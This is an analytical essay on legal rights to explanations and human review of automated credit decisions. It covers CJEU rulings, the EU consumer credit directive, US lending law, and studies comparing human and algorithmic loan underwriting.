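Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* interprets the judgment as covering banks whose staff take part in decisions but almost always follow the score. The CJEU relied on what happens to people with low scores, which the overall rate of agreement can hide. A loan officer who follows the score in 98 of 100 files may therefore be a less clear example than they seem.

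| | Bank A | Bank B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants above the cut-off, all approved | 60 | 95 |
| Applicants below the cut-off | 40 | 5 |
| Of those, refused | 38 | 3 |
| Files in which the officer follows the score | 98 | 98 |
| Share of low scorers refused | 95% | 60% |

Bank A refuses nearly everyone with a low score, so the bureau has probably made the decision. Bank B lends to two of the five low scorers, so the bureau could fairly argue that its score did not determine the outcome. Five files are too few to prove anything, but the same proportions over a year would be good evidence.

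Bank A's officer may spend half an hour on every file and agree with 38 of the 40 low scores because they are right. Her own decisions might then count as meaningfully human, but the score behind them would still be an automated decision by the bureau. A more accurate score is also more likely to count as a "decision", since careful officers will depart from it less often. This makes sense if the aim is to give applicants someone who can explain the result, because they need an explanation of a decisive score whether or not the officer was careful.

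The ruling puts bureaus in an awkward position, though, because their duties depend on what their customers do. To deal with this, a bureau could require each bank to report what share of low-scoring applicants it approves, a figure regulators would also find useful.

### What the bureau has to explain

A second case settled how much a credit bureau has to tell people. An Austrian phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month after an automated assessment by the bureau Dun & Bradstreet Austria found that she was not creditworthy enough. The bureau told her little more than that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". In 2019 an Austrian court ruled that the bureau had to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. She received nothing further, and the city of Vienna refused to enforce the ruling. The information she already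 had also seemed to be wrong, because it showed her credit standing as very good.

An expert appointed by the next court thought CK should get the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and a list of scores from the surrounding year so that she could check the formula. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held instead that she had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a form she could understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would satisfy that requirement. The explanation is meant to let people contest the result, which they can't do if they don't understand it.

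The CJEU suggested it could be enough to tell someone how far different data would have changed the result. For example, a credit bureau might tell an applicant that she would have passed if she had missed no payments in the past year. If she never missed one, she knows what to dispute. Such explanations are short and reveal little of the scoring formula.

Any of several changes would usually have reversed a refusal. A refused applicant might have passed with €400 more income or a different address. A credit bureau that prefers not to discuss addresses could mention only the income. Regulators could prevent this by requiring the bureau to list every factor whose change alone would have reversed the refusal.

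A credit bureau can no longer withhold an explanation simply by claiming a trade secret. It must give the information it considers secret to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much the applicant may see. The CJEU also ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake. Having a regulator or court review the information is a sensible compromise, because a regulator can check a formula that an applicant could not follow, but it is slow. The CJEU ruled more than five years after the first Austrian court had found in CK's favour, probably too late for the explanation to help her get the phone.

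### The EU's new right to human intervention

Both cases turned on whether a decision was automated in the sense of Article 22. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), on consumer credit, largely avoids that question. Under its Article 18, a consumer can obtain "human intervention" whenever the lender's assessment *involves* automated processing of personal data, even if an employee made the final decision. It consists of three rights:

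- to a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision
- to give the lender her own point of view
- to have the lender review both the assessment and the decision.

A lender that refuses an application must tell the applicant without delay. If the assessment was automated, the lender must also tell her so, and inform her of her right to a human assessment and how to contest the decision. People rarely use rights they haven't heard of, so this notice may matter as much as the review itself.

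Article 18 also bars lenders from using health data, other sensitive categories of data or information from social networks, and from basing the assessment only on credit history. They must look at income and expenses. This should help people who have no credit history because they have never borrowed.

A lender may grant credit only if the assessment indicates that the consumer is likely to repay, so a reviewer who wants to reverse a refusal needs evidence that changes the assessment, such as a new employment contract. The European Union (2023) also notes in recital 56 that a review need not lead to a loan.

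Article 18 does not specify the reviewer's training, the time allowed or whether the reviewer may be the person who refused the application. The legal scholar Guillem Izquierdo, in *Los derechos del consumidor*, considers it debatable whether these guarantees are effective and thinks they may do little for consumers. His worry is reasonable, because a lender could comply with the wording by having an employee rerun the same model on the same data and report the same result.

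The Cyprus News Agency reported that the new rules took effect on 20 November 2026. Many Europeans may still be unable to use the right, because a directive normally binds private lenders only once it is written into national law. Governments had until November 2025 to pass such laws. According to Jornal Económico's *Bruxelas dá dois meses a Portugal e outros 15 membros para transpôr* (2026), the European Commission sent formal warnings to 23 countries in January 2026 and second warnings to 16 of them, including France, Spain, Poland, the Netherlands and Cyprus, on 1 October. Those 16 had two months to respond before the Commission could take them to court.

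The directive also excludes mortgages and most loans above €100,000, even though being refused these loans does the most harm. Mortgage applicants must still rely on the GDPR and separate mortgage rules.

The AI Act classes credit scoring as high-risk, except when it is used to detect financial fraud, and adds duties for the lender as an organisation. From December 2027, a bank will have to assess a scoring system's effects on fundamental rights before using it. But the Act accepts a human on the loop, who monitors the system without deciding each case, so it won't by itself ensure that a refused applicant can deal with a person. The consumer credit directive requires lenders to provide that contact if the applicant asks for it.

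### The American approach: reasons without a reviewer

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender to respond within 30 days of receiving a completed application. A lender that refuses must give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to get them, and it may not merely say that the applicant failed to reach the required score. Neither the Act nor the regulation requires anyone at the lender to read the file, before or after the refusal.

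The official commentary on Regulation B describes ways to identify the reasons for a denial based on a points score. One is to compare the denied applicant, factor by factor, with those who barely passed. In this invented example, the cut-off is 160 points.

| Factor | Applicant | Average for people who just passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 40 | 65 | 25 |
| Current debt | 25 | 45 | 20 |
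| Time in job | 20 | 22 | 2 |
| Length of credit history | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Total | 115 | 162 | 47 |

The lender would name payment history and current debt as its reasons. Both are accurate, but they don't show the applicant what would have changed the result. If she fixed only her payment history, she would gain 25 points, reach 140 and still be refused. She would have to fix both problems to reach 160. The kind of explanation the CJEU suggested would make this clear, so the two approaches would work well together.

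The method is harder to apply to machine-learning models, in which the effect of one factor depends on the others. The CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, said in 2022 that complexity does not excuse a lender from giving specific reasons, so a lender can't lawfully use a model if it can't work out why the model refused people. In 2023 the CFPB added that ticking the nearest item on the government's sample form isn't enough if that item isn't the real reason. For instance, a lender that cuts someone's credit limit because of where she shops can't just write "purchasing history".

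A second federal law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, helps people correct the data. A lender that refuses someone because of a credit report must name the bureau and disclose any score it used, along with the main factors that lowered the score. The applicant can then get a free copy of the report and dispute errors, which the bureau must usually investigate within 30 days. But even if the bureau corrects its file, the lender has no duty to reconsider its decision, so the applicant may have to apply again.

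Giving applicants reasons is a weak defence against discrimination, because a lender can give every applicant accurate reasons while its model's factors work against one group. Lawyers have traditionally addressed this through disparate impact, the principle that a policy can be unlawful because of its unequal effects even if nobody intended them. In 2026 the CFPB removed disparate impact from Regulation B, though the duty to give reasons remains. People can still bring disparate impact claims about mortgages under federal housing law, and several states have their own rules.

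Some states have also moved towards human review. Colorado's 2024 AI law covered lending and would have let people appeal adverse decisions, with human review where technically feasible. Legislators delayed the law, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower one that keeps a qualified form of human review and is due to start on 1 January 2027. In California, new privacy rules will let people opt out of some automated decisions from January 2027 unless the business lets them appeal to a person who can overturn the result. The rules mention lending, but California's privacy law exempts most of the data that banks collect under federal financial privacy law, so few borrowers are likely to benefit.

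### What lenders' judgement adds

The value of human review depends partly on whether people have information that a model lacks. In *Machine plus man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2020) tested this with companies that sell goods to other businesses on credit. The companies subscribed to a platform that scored each customer from 0 to 100 with a neural network and recommended a credit limit. The researchers randomly gave some companies a slider for raising or lowering the limit. The others kept the platform as it was.

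Portfolio credit risk fell more and future orders rose more at companies with the slider than at companies without it. The working paper, *Machine + Man* (2019), covers the 428 companies and their nearly 500,000 customers. The improvement in credit risk came entirely from private firms that published no accounts and had no social media presence. For other customers, the slider made no detectable difference. Where several suppliers competed for the same customer, companies with the slider took on more risk but gained more sales.

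This suggests that human judgement helps when the person deciding knows something missing from the data. One company had asked the platform to take account of its relationship with a customer and "specific knowledge of the business". An online lender has no such knowledge of a new applicant. Its reviewer can learn something new only if the applicant supplies it, so the applicant's right under the directive to give their point of view is more valuable than a second look at the same file.

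The experiment has limits. It followed lending for only three months after the slider appeared, and the loans carried no interest. Companies without the slider could sometimes depart from the recommendations too, so the trial compared companies with more and less discretion, not people with a machine. Costello also sat on the platform's advisory board.

Mark Jansen, Hieu Nguyen and Amin Shams made the more direct comparison in *Rise of the Machines*, a randomised experiment at one of the ten largest US car lenders. Loans underwritten by an algorithm earned 10.2% higher profits and had a 6.8% lower default rate than loans underwritten by people. If 100 of every 1,000 loans underwritten by people defaulted, about 93 of the algorithm's would. People did about as well as the algorithm on simple, low-risk loans, but much worse on risky and complex ones.

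Evidence from car loans suggests that lenders benefit least from human judgment in hard cases, which is a problem for the usual plan of automating easy cases and sending hard ones to staff. The plan still makes sense if a case is hard because information is missing and the employee can obtain it, but it makes much less sense if the employee has the same complicated file as the machine.

The machine's advantage was also larger where human underwriters had more room to serve their own interests at the lender's expense. For example, an underwriter whose bonus depends on the number of loans has a reason to approve a doubtful one. Higher profits and fewer defaults benefit the lender, but they don't show that borrowers were treated more fairly. Default rates also leave out applicants who would have repaid but whom either method rejected.

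A Chinese lender's experience fits both experiments. According to the slides *The value of Man in AI and Man*, the company, in Zhejiang province, relied only on human judgement for small-business loans from 2016 to 2020. It then let an AI model decide alone until mid-2023, when it brought loan officers back to decide with the model's advice. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, found that the officers added more profit when they used "soft" information, meaning facts that are hard to put into a database, and less when their interests conflicted with the company's.

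### Bias in loan officers' decisions

Human discretion also leaves room for prejudice. In *Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending* (2021), Will Dobbie, Andres Liberman, Daniel Paravisini and Vikram Pathania studied a high-cost British lender, using differences between loan examiners much as researchers use differences between judges. They found bias against immigrant and older applicants when they measured the loans by long-run profit, but none when they used the short-run measure the company used to evaluate its examiners. The examiners may therefore have been doing what the company rewarded, and training them to be less prejudiced might have changed little.

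Automation can reduce such disparities. Sabrina Howell and colleagues found that American banks made a larger share of their pandemic relief loans to Black-owned businesses after automating that lending. The government guaranteed the loans, so the banks had little reason to worry about default, and the result may not apply to ordinary credit. However, Robert Bartlett and colleagues (2022) found that online mortgage lenders charged Black and Latino borrowers more than white borrowers of equal risk on conventional loans, much as other lenders did.

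A model can also learn bias from the people it replaces. In 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general alleged that the student lender Earnest had trained a model on arbitrary human decisions and had not tested it for unequal effects. Earnest settled for $2.5 million.

Loan officers may make better decisions if their employer asks them to question the model. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment by Tian Lu of Arizona State University in which officers encouraged to evaluate AI recommendations critically made more accurate and fairer decisions. In some cases, disagreeing with the model benefited both lender and borrower. In Green and Chen's less encouraging experiments, members of the public introduced racial bias when they used risk scores. Lu's participants were professionals making real loans, so his result is the better guide to what a bank could achieve,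 though officers at another lender might respond differently.

### Review or reasons

Whether an accurate reason or a human review protects a borrower better depends on why the lender refused her. If her file contains someone else's debts, an accurate reason is usually enough to expose the mistake. Suppose a bank refuses 1,000 people, 60 of them because of wrong records. If 5% of refused applicants ask for a review, and those with wrong records are as likely to ask as anyone else, only three of the 60 will get one. If the bank instead tells all 60 why it refused them, for example because of two missed payments on a car loan, each of them can see that something is wrong. Once someone corrects the record, the software can score the application again without any human judgement.

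An explanation for a credit refusal helps less when the data are right but incomplete. The nurse whose year of caring for her father was counted as unemployment needs a person who can consider her new contract and change the decision. For applicants like her, such a review helps more than any explanation, though she still needs the explanation to know which document to send.

Human review also works better on request than for every file, because reviewers introduce errors as well as correct them. The reviewer in the earlier calculation helped only when the model was wrong more than about 11% of the time. Among 100 applicants who can point to a specific mistake, the model might be wrong about 30 of them. At the same rates (40% of errors corrected, 5% of correct outputs overturned), the reviewer would correct 12 errors and introduce three or four. Giving applicants good reasons for a decision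 improves this ratio, because it discourages hopeless requests and prompts well-founded ones.

The reason a lender gives for refusing credit doesn't protect the applicant if it is false, and applicants can't easily tell whether it is. CK's file showed excellent credit, but the assessment used in the decision showed the opposite. Regulators can test for false reasons by taking a sample of refusals, correcting the factor the lender named in each and running the model again. If the score barely changes, that factor was not the real reason for the refusal.

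If a law could require only one of accurate reasons and human review, accurate reasons would be the better choice for small loans, since every rejected applicant would get them and they cost little to give. For a mortgage, the lender should provide both, since a refusal can keep a family from buying a house and a review takes only half an hour of an employee's time. The reviewer should read the applicant's new evidence before seeing the score. The lender should also publish how often reviews change the result, because a lender that changes no decisions after thousands of requests is probably not reviewing them.
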